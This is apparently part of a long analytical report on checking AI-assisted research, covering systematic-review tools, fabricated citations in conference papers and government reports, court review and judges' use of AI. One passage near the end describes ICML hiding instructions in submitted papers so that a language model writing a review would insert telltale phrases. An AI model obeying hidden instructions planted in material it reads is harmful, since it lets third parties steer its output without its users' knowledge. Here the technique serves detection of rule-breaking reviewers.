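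An organisation that publishes many reviews can spread the cost of testing across them, as Cochrane is doing in a study called CESAR. Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. Gartlehner describes the plan in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*. Between 10 and 15 teams updating Cochrane reviews will compare work done by people alone with partly and fully automated versions. They will measure time and errors in screening and data extraction, and how much the errors affect the conclusions. They will also run the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see whether the results stay the same. Cochrane expected results in late 2026.

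The researchers will stop testing a screening tool if its recall falls below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the results) falls below 95%. A tool that found 88 of 100 relevant studies would fail, because the upper end would be about 93%. A tool that found 18 of 20 would stay in the study, because with so few studies the upper end would be about 97%. Passing therefore means only that the results haven't ruled out good performance.

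The two thresholds come from a survey of what people in the field expected of AI. About a quarter of expectations were below 80% and a quarter above 95%. Asking users was a reasonable start because, as Thomas and Hair note, the field has no consensus on what is good enough. But the survey can't show how many studies a particular review could miss without changing its conclusion.

Gartlehner also discloses that one of his employers, RTI International, has invested in Nested Knowledge. He has no personal financial interest in either tool. The disclosure matters because review organisations are asking authors to rely on independent tests, and it may be hard to find people who can run them and have no ties to the industry.

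### Counts of fabricated references

Journals and conferences usually have much weaker safeguards than a systematic review, and fabricated references have passed through peer review in growing numbers.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) analysed every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three major language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). They found nearly 300 papers with at least one reference that matched no existing work. Most were from 2025, and half came from EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences. More than 100 of those EMNLP papers were in the main conference or its companion publication, Findings, rather than the smaller workshops.

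Nobody can look up every reference in thousands of papers by hand, so counts on this scale need software that compares references with databases. A failed match is weak evidence that a reference was invented. An author may have misspelled the title, or a preprint may have changed its title before publication. Databases also omit many books, government reports and non-English journals.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) shows how much difference a manual check can make. The researchers looked for fabricated references in papers on computing education. They checked 464 candidates by hand and classified only 30 as fabricated, in 14 papers. One of the 30 listed as its authors four prominent researchers in the field who had not written that paper, or any paper together that year. The total of 30 is probably an underestimate, because the researchers counted only cases they could verify.

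The verified cases appeared only in the most recent papers. There were careless authors long before then, so the timing suggests that AI caused most of the cases. They turned up at four conferences and in one journal. At the largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Those 17 came from seven publications, and one paper at another conference contained seven cases. Because the cases cluster in this way, counting affected papers gives a better idea of how many authors failed to check than counting references.

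Neither count measures how often a paper's findings are wrong. A paper can contain sound experiments and an invented reference in its introduction. But its author can't have read a reference that doesn't exist, so a reviewer has good reason to look harder at the rest of the paper.

### How a false reference spreads

Publication makes an invented reference look more real. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so once it indexes one paper with a false reference, a search for the title may return a result. A second author who checks only that the title appears in Google Scholar may then cite it too, raising its citation count. An AI research system may also copy the reference from the first paper without trying to open the work. Later language models may learn the false reference from both papers.

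People cited nonexistent papers before chatbots existed. Elsevier once used an invented article, "The art of writing a scientific article", to show authors how to format a reference. Anne-Wil Harzing, who studies citation data, reported in 2017 that hundreds of papers listed it, mostly because their authors had left the example in the template. The error was harmless because nobody was relying on the article's findings. An invented drug trial could do more damage if later papers repeated its supposed result.

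Searching for a work's title is the simplest check, but it becomes less reliable once a few papers have cited an invented work, because the search finds those citations. A checker then has to look for the work itself, on the journal's website or in a library. A journal can stop a false reference from spreading most easily before publication, because it has no control over the papers, databases and AI systems that later copy it.

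### What conferences and archives have done

The organisers of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, announced in November 2025 that they would treat invented references as a breach of the conference's code of ethics and reject papers that contained them. The policy keeps false references out of the conference's publications if someone finds them. But a rejected author can still remove the reference a reviewer noticed and submit the paper elsewhere without checking the rest.

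arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, restricted what it accepts. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Language models had made such articles quick to produce, and arXiv's volunteer moderators couldn't assess them all. The rule passes the work to peer reviewers, and Sakai and colleagues' count suggests that peer reviewers often miss invented references.

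Review organisations respond mainly by controlling which tools and methods their authors use. A journal rarely knows how its authors found their references, so it has to examine the finished paper.

### The burden on reviewers

Most peer reviewers are unpaid, and many already decline requests because they have too much to do. Asking them to check every reference would probably lead more of them to decline or to review carelessly. Supporters of institutional checking reply that this task doesn't need a specialist. Publishers already match references to databases to add links. They could do this when an author submits a paper, then have staff investigate any references that don't match. Reviewers could then spend their time on the few sources that the paper's conclusions depend on.

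Someone still has to pay the staff who check references. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 464 candidates, about 15 for every fabricated reference it confirmed. If each took ten minutes, the checking would take 77 hours. A large commercial publisher can afford this more easily than a small journal run by volunteers. Small journals could make authors do part of the work by requiring a link or a copy of the first page for any reference that the software can't match.

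Matching shows only that a source exists, so authors could misread several real studies and still pass. This is a serious limit, because careless authors may use software to remove invented references and leave the misreadings. Systematic reviewers address this problem by opening every included study and extracting its results on a form, which takes months. A journal could instead ask authors to quote the passage behind each claim that is essential to the argument, and have a reviewer read those passages. This check would miss errors in less important claims. Ding and colleagues have written a checklist for reviewing AI research systems that lists the kind of failure each item of evidence could reveal, and journals could use a similar list to decide what to request.

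### Wrongly accused authors

Automatic checks can also lead to false accusations against honest authors. Suppose a conference receives 5,000 papers with 40 references each, and one reference in 1,000 is fabricated. The software catches 190 of the 200 fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of the 199,800 genuine ones. Only about 9% of its 2,188 warnings concern a fabricated reference. A conference that rejected papers based on these warnings alone would punish far more honest authors than careless ones.

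The mistakes would affect some researchers more than others. A historian citing an uncatalogued pamphlet, or a public health researcher citing a report in Vietnamese, would receive more warnings than a computer scientist whose sources are all online. A fair procedure would treat each warning as a question, give the author time to supply the document, and have a person decide. An author who cited a real source can usually answer in minutes, while one who cited an invented source has no document to send.

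Editors need to use judgement even when an error is confirmed. Reference software can merge two real entries, and a co-author may have added a false reference without telling the others. Such causes explain one wrong title with a working link much more easily than seven references to papers that never existed. An editor would use this evidence better by asking for a correction to the wrong title and investigating the whole paper with the seven false references than by applying the same penalty to both.

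## The view that institutions should check: government reports and advice

Policy reports have no equivalent of a journal's referees or an opposing lawyer, so ministers may act on one before anyone has checked its sources. The people affected did not choose the adviser, and they often can't avoid the result. A jobseeker may distrust the consultants who reviewed the welfare system but still has to live under its rules. Supporters of institutional checking conclude that the department should verify the evidence, because it orders, pays for and uses the report.

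In each of the following cases, someone outside the institution found the false sources after publication.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework automatically penalises people on welfare who don't meet obligations such as looking for work. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF*, officials disclosed in November 2024 that some cancellations of income support might have been unlawful. The next month, the employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to check whether the system, including its computer code, matched the law and official policy. The contract was worth about A$440,000.

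Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. SightsIn Plus credits Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, with finding the errors in it. The Australian Financial Review asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about them on August 22, and the department released the newspaper's list of errors under freedom-of-information law. Deloitte had cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she confirmed did not exist, one of them on five pages. It had also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find, and given the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. Deloitte cited Carney's article to support a point about modular software design, but the newspaper described it as arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*,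 add that the report contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse the code. At the end of the review, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete the citations in the required style. They gave the software a full list of sources and the draft citations, then reviewed the output, correcting some errors but missing others. The formatting introduced false sources, so checking the references before that step would not have caught them.

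Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, disputed part of this account. She wrote to Deloitte that nobody had told her department AI was the cause, and demanded the return of the last instalment, A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. Deloitte refunded that amount, according to the Australian Greens' press release about a Senate hearing, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* gives the refund as $290,000, roughly the value of the whole contract in US dollars. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

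The department published a corrected report on October 3, the Friday before a long weekend in much of Australia. Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes and revised the case summary, but said that its findings and recommendations had not changed. This is plausible for the findings based on the code, since they did not depend on academic articles. But Deloitte based its claim on a review directed by its own chief risk officer. Deloitte's list of its September changes included a new note on the agreed use of AI for the code but none on the use of AI for the citations. The department had to replace the report again in February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

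### Two reports in Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had two similar cases in 2025. One was its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools that cost more than $755,000. Radio-Canada found that 15 of its citations did not exist, according to Ground News' summary of press coverage, *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations* (2025). Bernard Davis, then education minister, said the false citations had not affected the recommendations. The academics who led the work said they did not know where the errors came from and could "only assume that it happened with government", according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. A record of who changed the references, and when, could have settled the question.

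The second case was a 526-page health service staffing plan that Deloitte wrote for about $1.6 million. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* revealed that the plan cited research papers that did not exist. CTV News describes one of them, on the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers locally instead of overseas. The plan was meant to guide ten years of hiring, so this source directly concerned a choice the province had to make.

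Deloitte acknowledged the wrong citations but stood by the plan, according to Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*. The recommendations may still be right, but to show that, the firm would have to identify real evidence for each claim that relied on a non-existent paper.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report with more than 500 citations on chronic disease in children. A week later Kennard and Manto (2025) reported on the news site NOTUS, in *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*, that seven of the cited studies did not exist. CBS News reported in *RFK Jr.'s "MAHA" report contained nonexistent studies* that one researcher had studied anxiety in children but had not written the paper listed under her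 name.

The White House blamed "formatting issues" and posted a new version within hours. NOTUS found that the new version replaced two of the false citations with real studies by the same authors and the other five with completely different references. Replacing a citation but keeping the claim reverses the usual order of research, in which the evidence comes first. An official who removes a false source should check whether anything else supports the sentence, and delete the sentence if nothing does.

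*White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* (Dyer, 2025) found that the corrections had introduced new errors. Several researchers whose studies the MAHA report cited accurately said that their work did not support its conclusions. Their complaint is more damaging than the seven false citations, which make up a little over 1% of the total, because it casts doubt on how the commission used real evidence. The White House maintained that the errors did not affect the report's substance. Georges Benjamin, head of the American Public Health Association, thought the report should be "junked", according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*.

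### South Africa withdraws a draft policy

In April 2026 South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy, which it had published for public comment, after the news outlet News24 found that at least six of the draft's 67 academic sources did not exist. ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy* reports that the journals were real, but editors of several confirmed that they had never published the articles. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the failure had compromised the policy's "integrity and credibility". *A government used AI to write its AI regulations* (Maruccia, 2026) reports that he also promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

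Malatsi treated the false sources as a reason to doubt the whole document, while the governments in the other cases treated them as errors in the footnotes. Malatsi could do this more easily because the policy was still a draft and nobody had acted on it.

According to George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, outside researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in a 2025 threat report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were incorrect. Instead of withdrawing the report, ENISA later issued a version that fixed some of the links.

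### Proven and suspected AI use

A non-existent source does not by itself prove that someone used AI, and the other evidence differs between the cases.

| Document | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|
| Deloitte's report for Australia | Deloitte confirmed that AI tools had caused citation errors |
| Newfoundland and Labrador's health plan | Deloitte said it had "selectively used" AI to support citations |
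| ENISA's threat reports | The agency admitted it, according to iAfrica |
| "Make America Healthy Again" report | Dozens of footnotes contained "oaicite", a marker associated with ChatGPT; the White House would not comment |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | The minister called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation" |
| Newfoundland and Labrador's Education Accord | Suspicion based on the false citations |

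Deloitte denied using AI to write the health plan itself, in a statement reported in Ground News' *Opposition, union leaders say fake citations in N.L. health plan*. The "oaicite" markers in the American report are good evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find or format its references, but they don't show that ChatGPT wrote the text or invented the seven studies.

### From contractor to minister

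In the Australian case, the Deloitte staff who completed the citations had the first chance to catch the false sources. They had the source list and, if it was accurate, could have compared the finished footnotes with it. Whoever approved the report for delivery had the next chance. That person needed to check the final version, after the last use of AI, because a check of an earlier draft would have missed later changes.

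The department could then have checked the report before accepting it. An official who searched for a few of the cited titles might have found that some of the works did not exist.

A minister can't be expected to open every source in a 237-page report, but he can ask which official accepted it, who checked the sources and what they found. If nobody can answer, he has good reason to delay a decision. Deloitte is responsible for supplying false sources, the officials for accepting them, and the minister for any decision he bases on the report. The finance department oversees the arrangement under which the government hired Deloitte, but it learned of the errors from the press.

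People on welfare are affected by these reports but have little claim against the contractor. In its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte stated that its work was solely for the Australian government and that it accepted no duty of care to anyone else. Someone who wrongly lost payments would probably have to challenge the government's decision instead. People Matters reports that the department planned to start restoring the framework on October 26, 2026, if further assurance work and system tests succeeded, so these reviews help determine when people can lose their payments again.

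### Controls before publication

The Aqua Book, the UK government's guidance on analysis, recommends matching quality assurance to the risk and complexity of the work and naming the people responsible for it. For an early discussion of tutoring, an official might check only the main claim. Before the government pays for a national tutoring programme, someone who did not write the briefing should open every study behind the expected gain in scores and search for contrary evidence. The department should also publish its references and searches, as systematic reviewers do, so that outsiders can look for what it missed.

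General rules on AI in government are less specific about sources. The UK's AI Playbook of February 2025 calls for meaningful human control at the right stages, and Canada's guide on generative AI makes federal staff responsible for the content they produce with it. Since September 2024, Australia has required agencies to name officials accountable for AI and to publish statements about how they use it. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office reserved its strictest safeguards for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, for example on people's rights. Using a chatbot to tidy footnotes could easily fall outside that category.

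Contracts can be more precise. iAfrica reports that the Canadian government now requires bidders to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning" and can assess the risks before or after it awards a contract. But this requirement does not cover uses that a firm adds later. Deloitte told the Australian department that it planned to use AI on the code, but the errors came from a use that the department had not approved. A better contract would also require the firm to report any later use and to supply the source passage that supports each important claim. The department could then withhold the final payment until its own staff had checked a sample of those claims.

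A refund of A$97,587 is unlikely to worry a large consultancy, but losing government work might. In December 2025, officials told senators they were reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Governments must hold their own staff to the same standard. Shepherd, a policy scholar at Carleton University, told Medicine Hat News (2025) that a federal employee who submitted work based on false evidence would face at least a reprimand.

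Freedom-of-information requests and audits mostly take place after publication. An audit office can examine whether a department checked the evidence for a programme, but often only after the money has been spent. Both controls depend on good records. If the department keeps the brief, the search results, the drafts and the names of those who approved them, an auditor can find out where a false source entered.

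### When a court reviews the evidence

A court can sometimes stop a decision that rests on poor evidence. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a government agency must not act in an "arbitrary and capricious" way. Judges ask whether the agency considered the important issues and gave a reasoned explanation that fits the evidence it had. They can't overturn a policy just because they disagree with it.

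In June 2026 the US health department, HHS, cancelled more than 50 grants for preventing teenage pregnancy and announced new conditions for future ones. Programmes would have to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Two counties and two organisations sued. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up seven articles that HHS had cited in its funding notices and could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be invented, and three had titles similar to articles in other journals. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that one of those real articles was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, although HHS had cited it on the subject of adolescents' decisions.

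On August 19, Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the new policy while the case continues. In his opinion (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), he called such false references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he did not find that HHS had used AI. He also criticised HHS for vague conditions, for failing to explain why all programmes should focus on abstinence, and for not acknowledging that it had changed its position. The law reserves part of the funding for copying programmes already proven to work, yet HHS itself had noted a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy, a problem that correcting the five footnotes would not have solved.

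The ruling is preliminary. Government lawyers had told Cooper that they could not discuss the merits fully in an emergency hearing, and Cooper (2026) noted in *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that HHS could appeal. He did not restore the cancelled grants. In his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he found that whether his court could restore them to the plaintiffs that had held them was too close a question at this stage. One plaintiff without a grant had a stronger case on that point but had not shown irreparable harm. The same legal test also applies when nobody suspects AI. In 2025 another judge threw out earlier conditions for the programme as "contrived out of thin air", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Cuts Trump HHS Teen Pregnancy Prevention Grant Conditions* (2025).

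When American courts review an agency's decision, they consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time. At the hearing, government lawyers offered a less strict reading of the new conditions, and Cooper rejected it because it came from them, not HHS. By the same logic, HHS could not defend its original notices by finding real studies afterwards, although it could issue new notices based on those studies. Agencies therefore have a reason to check their sources before they act.

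Court review covers far fewer documents than the other controls. Cooper could review the funding notices because they disqualified some applicants. The "Make America Healthy Again" report disqualified nobody, so a similar challenge to it would probably fail. People also need enough money to sue, and a temporary order may come too late for a programme that has already lost its staff.

### Delay, cost and secrecy

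Ministers sometimes need advice within hours, and a full check could delay it until it is useless. Officials can then mark the claims they have not verified and check them afterwards. But urgency explains few of these failures. HHS cited only seven articles on body literacy, and a librarian could probably have looked them up in a morning. Deloitte's Australian review took about six months, and both of the Newfoundland and Labrador plans were meant to last ten years.

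Cost is a bigger problem for small governments, which may have no specialist to judge whether a study supports a claim. They can still afford to check the most important sources in an expensive report. One per cent of the fee for the Newfoundland and Labrador health plan would pay for 200 hours of checking at $80 an hour.

Officials also need some privacy to tell a minister that a favoured policy is weak. If they expect every draft to become public, they may put less of their advice in writing, which would leave auditors with even less to examine. A department can reduce this risk by publishing the evidence and searches while keeping the recommendation private. Some secrets, such as intelligence sources, have to stay out of the published version, but an official with the right clearance can check them.

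Checks can also protect the department more than the public. In her letter to Deloitte, Rishniw warned of reputational risk to both the firm and her department. Deloitte later sent the department a marked-up copy showing its revisions, under the heading "Not for distribution". Anyone who had relied on the first version needed that information to see which passages had changed. A department should publish a list of corrections and state which conclusions it has re-examined. An audit office could also test a sample of references in reports the department has not chosen. In Australia an academic found the false sources, but a department can't count on an academic to read every report.

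## The view that some tasks should stay with people

Some people argue that people should do a few tasks themselves, however well someone could check an AI system's version. Their reason is that checking doesn't show whether anyone has thought about the question. An audit office could open every source in a department's briefing and find nothing wrong without learning whether anyone there had done so. This hardly matters for most research, but they argue that it matters a great deal for those few tasks.

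One reason to leave some tasks to people is that the value of the work lies in a person having done it. Suppose two judges issue equally sound judgments. The first read the evidence and worked out her reasons. The second had an AI system draft the judgment, checked that every citation was right, and signed it. The party who lost before the second judge can complain that nobody considered her argument, even though she can't point to a mistake. A critic would reply that the judge adopted the reasons by signing, as judges do with a law clerk's draft. That reply is convincing only if the judge would have objected to a draft that wrongly favoured the other side.

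The other reason to keep some tasks with people is that a nominal check can make a poor process look respectable. Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, developed this argument about algorithms that score people, such as software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again.

### Green's argument about human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials may override the machine, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term. An official who approves everything without looking would technically comply with the first kind. The second and third kinds assume that people can tell good algorithmic advice from bad, but most of the research Green cites contradicts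 this.

Green's second criticism is that these policies legitimize tools that agencies should not use at all. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from a risk-assessment tool called COMPAS, provided that the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The court relied on the judge's discretion to approve the tool without resolving its own doubts about it.

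Oversight also shifts blame onto the people using the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators and the vendors blamed the operators. Yet the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for important decisions before they adopt it. He would forbid some uses outright, but he does not want to ban algorithms altogether or remove human oversight. For the remaining uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests.

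| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows it helps | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows it helps |

If an agency wants people to oversee an algorithm, Green would also require it to show by experiment that they can do so. The agency would test members of the public first, then the officials who would do the job, and would keep monitoring those officials after adopting the algorithm. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

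### Scores and sources

Green limited his argument to people who judge a single prediction at the moment an algorithm makes it. A judge who sees a risk score can't look up whether the defendant will be arrested again, and if she detains him she may never learn whether the score was wrong. An official reading a research report, by contrast, can open the studies it cites. Green notes that judging a prediction is harder than making one, but confirming that a study supports a sentence is usually much easier than finding the study. His first criticism is therefore weaker for claims with a source that the reader can open.

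It remains strong for omissions, because finding the four trials missing from the tutoring briefing would mean repeating much of the search.

Green's second criticism applies to any kind of software. If a department gives an analyst an hour to approve 100 citations and then says a human reviewed the briefing, it creates the false assurance he warns about. To apply his remedy, the department could plant errors in some sample briefings, give analysts an hour with each, and decline to adopt the tool if the analysts miss too many.

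### Judging

Two US federal judges withdrew rulings in 2025 after the parties pointed out errors, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, said an intern had used ChatGPT on a securities case. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on an order that temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. Both said the rulings were issued without the usual review, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges had signed them.

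Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that Wingate's order in the Mississippi case listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, attributed four phrases to the law that were not in it, and cited declarations from four people who did not appear in the record. When the state complained, Wingate replaced the order with a backdated, corrected version and called the mistakes "clerical". The corrected version still cited a case that did not exist. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had refused to adopt an AI rule for lawyers, cancelled his later injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge. It imposed no penalty and did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

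These cases show that two judges' offices checked badly, not that a judge who checked well would be wrong to use AI. The better argument for a limit is that judges have power over people. Senator Charles Grassley, who questioned both judges, wrote that judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind the parties, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error Ridden Rulings*.

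The judiciary of England and Wales allows AI to support judges' decisions but not replace them. Its lead judge for AI, Sir Colin Birss, issued this rule on October 9 in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not decide the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of the evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools with web access disabled, which rules out deep research agents that search the open web.

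Earlier advice to judges is stricter about research. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists legal research and legal analysis as tasks for which AI is not recommended, although judges may use it to remind themselves of material they would recognise as correct. They must always read the underlying documents. Birss applied much the same test in 2023, when he used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. According to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), he said he already knew the answer and could tell whether ChatGPT's version was acceptable.

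It is harder to say whether people should keep the tasks that come before a decision. The English judiciary has tried AI for summaries, chronologies and document analysis. If a chronology omits one phone call, the judge may misunderstand who knew what, even though she still makes the decision herself. She could guard against this by reading all the documents, but that would take up much of the time the chronology saved. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge who reviewed the criminal courts, has suggested relying on AI summaries of witness statements for case management, according to Nation.Cymru's *Justice Secretary David Lammy to push for more use of AI* (2026). Relying on a summary is easier to defend for setting a hearing date than for deciding which witnesses the court will hear.

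Under the position statement, judges must review, verify and approve every AI output. Green distrusts this kind of requirement. But Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that the pilots also tested how much human checking the tools needed, which is the sort of evidence Green asks agencies for. He would also want public approval, whereas here a steering group chaired by the lead AI judge assesses new tools.

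In FJL v TGO, the South African judge Ingrid Opperman drew a line between using AI for help and letting it decide a matter or make the final check, according to ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*. Another South African case shows why the final check matters. Judge Bezuidenhout, who could not find several cases that a party had cited, asked ChatGPT about two of them as an experiment, and it replied that both existed.

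### Peer review

The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, barred its peer reviewers in June 2023 from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques of them. The main reason was confidentiality, since applications contain unpublished ideas and a reviewer who pastes one into a chatbot can't be sure where the text will go. In December 2023, the National Science Foundation adopted a narrower rule that forbade reviewers to upload proposals to AI tools it had not approved.

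Confidentiality justifies limiting particular tools. If a funder ran a model on its own computers and kept no copies, the confidentiality objection would largely disappear. Another objection would remain, which is that an editor invites a reviewer for that person's judgement and could ask a model for its assessment herself. A reviewer who starts from a model's list of weaknesses may also concentrate on those and miss a flaw that only a specialist would see.

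Conferences have taken different approaches to AI in peer review. In 2026, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, barred one group of reviewers from using language models and let another use them to understand papers and polish their own wording, but not to judge the work. AAAI, another AI conference, added a labelled AI review without a score to the human reviews of papers submitted for its 2026 meeting. Editors could see which review came from a machine, so they were less likely to count it as an expert's opinion.

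### Framing policy options

The way a briefing is written can determine an official's decision, even if every sentence is true. In an invented example, an official must choose between tutoring and free school breakfasts. Tutoring costs £500 per pupil, raises test scores by five points and adds one day of attendance a year. Breakfasts cost £100 per pupil, raise scores by half a point and add four days.

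In a hypothetical comparison of two school programmes, tutoring costs £100 for each test-score point gained, and breakfasts cost £200. For each extra day at school, tutoring costs £500 and breakfasts cost £25. If an official asks a deep research agent for the cheapest way to raise test scores, the answer is tutoring. If she asks how to help pupils who are falling behind, the agent has to choose a measure, such as test scores or attendance, and that choice largely decides the answer. The official may see only the resulting ranking and its sound citations.

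An agent can narrow the choice in other ways. If it accepts only randomised trials, it will drop options that are hard to test in a trial, such as changing how the government funds schools. If it presents tutoring first and in most detail, the official may treat tutoring as the default and look for faults in the other options. Green reports experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk score. He adds that people often don't realise this. The experiments concerned sentencing and pretrial release, so they are only indirect evidence about briefings, but the effect could easily be similar.

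Framing is harder to correct than a false statement. Nation.Cymru reports that, according to a review, police used a football match invented by Microsoft's Copilot to help justify banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a game in England in November 2025. Anyone could have checked whether the invented match took place, but readers can't look up an option that a briefing never mentioned.

Human advisers frame choices too, and some do so deliberately. But a minister can ask an adviser why she left out breakfasts, and may know her leanings from past advice. Supporters of a limit would therefore have officials write the question, the options and the measures of success before they use an AI system, then let it search for evidence on each. This resembles a technique that Green considers promising, in which people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. If the search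 turned up another option, the official would have to decide whether to add it.

### Objections to keeping tasks with people

Bans are hard to enforce. Neals's intern broke both the judge's policy and the law school's, according to FedScoop. English judges do not generally have to describe the research behind a judgment, so the parties may never learn that a judge used AI. ICML caught some reviewers who broke its stricter rule. It had hidden instructions in the papers that made a language model include particular phrases in its review. ICML then rejected hundreds of papers by authors who had broken the rule as reviewers. The hidden instructions would miss a reviewer who noticed the phrases or retyped a passage.

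A ban may also make errors harder to find. If an intern may use AI for research as long as he tells the judge, his disclosure gives her a reason to check his citations closely. Under a ban, an intern who uses AI anyway has a reason to hide it. Legal Tech Monitor's *In opinion footnote 5th Circuit calls out trial judges AI use* (2026) quotes Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit, who wrote that the public must not perceive judges as outsourcing their judgment to AI. Concern for appearances can make the problem worse, because courts could avoid that perception by keeping judges' AI use secret instead of controlling it.

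A rule that binds only judges would not stop people without lawyers from using AI, but wider limits could deny them help. Prince's *AI and the evolving risks to justice* reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in February 2026 that almost every individual without a lawyer now used AI. Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026) reports that Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, told peers that many judges found AI-assisted documents from such people shorter and easier to follow than unaided ones. Scotland's most senior judge, Lord Pentland, warned that inaccurate AI material makes cases take longer, according to LBC's *AI is ‘entering the courtroom to stay’*. Carr and Pentland could both be right, since a document that is easy to follow can still contain a false citation.

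Limiting judges' use of AI also has drawbacks. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), Vos argued that AI would make justice faster and cheaper. Someone waiting two years for a hearing might prefer a judge who relied on an AI summary to one who had no time to hear the case.

Finally, people make mistakes without AI. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. A ban based on accuracy should rest on a comparison between AI and a busy judge or official working unaided, not a careful one with unlimited time. But someone who thinks a judge owes the parties her own consideration could still object to AI, however accurate it is. One judge, writing in Law360's *Judges On AI*, avoids choosing between these concerns by analysing the case before using AI and verifying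 the result afterwards.

### Evidence that would justify a limit

Courts could test how AI chronologies affect judging by giving judges realistic case files, some with an AI chronology that omits an important event. If judges with the chronology reached different decisions from those without it, courts would have good reason to have people write chronologies. If the omission made no difference because the judges read the documents anyway, courts could let AI write them, provided that this still saved time. No such test would justify letting AI decide cases if the objection is that people are owed a human decision. Vos has said that the public will probably come to accept AI decisions, according to Legal Cheek. Surveys could test that prediction, and people who had lost a case would give more informative answers than people who had never been to court.

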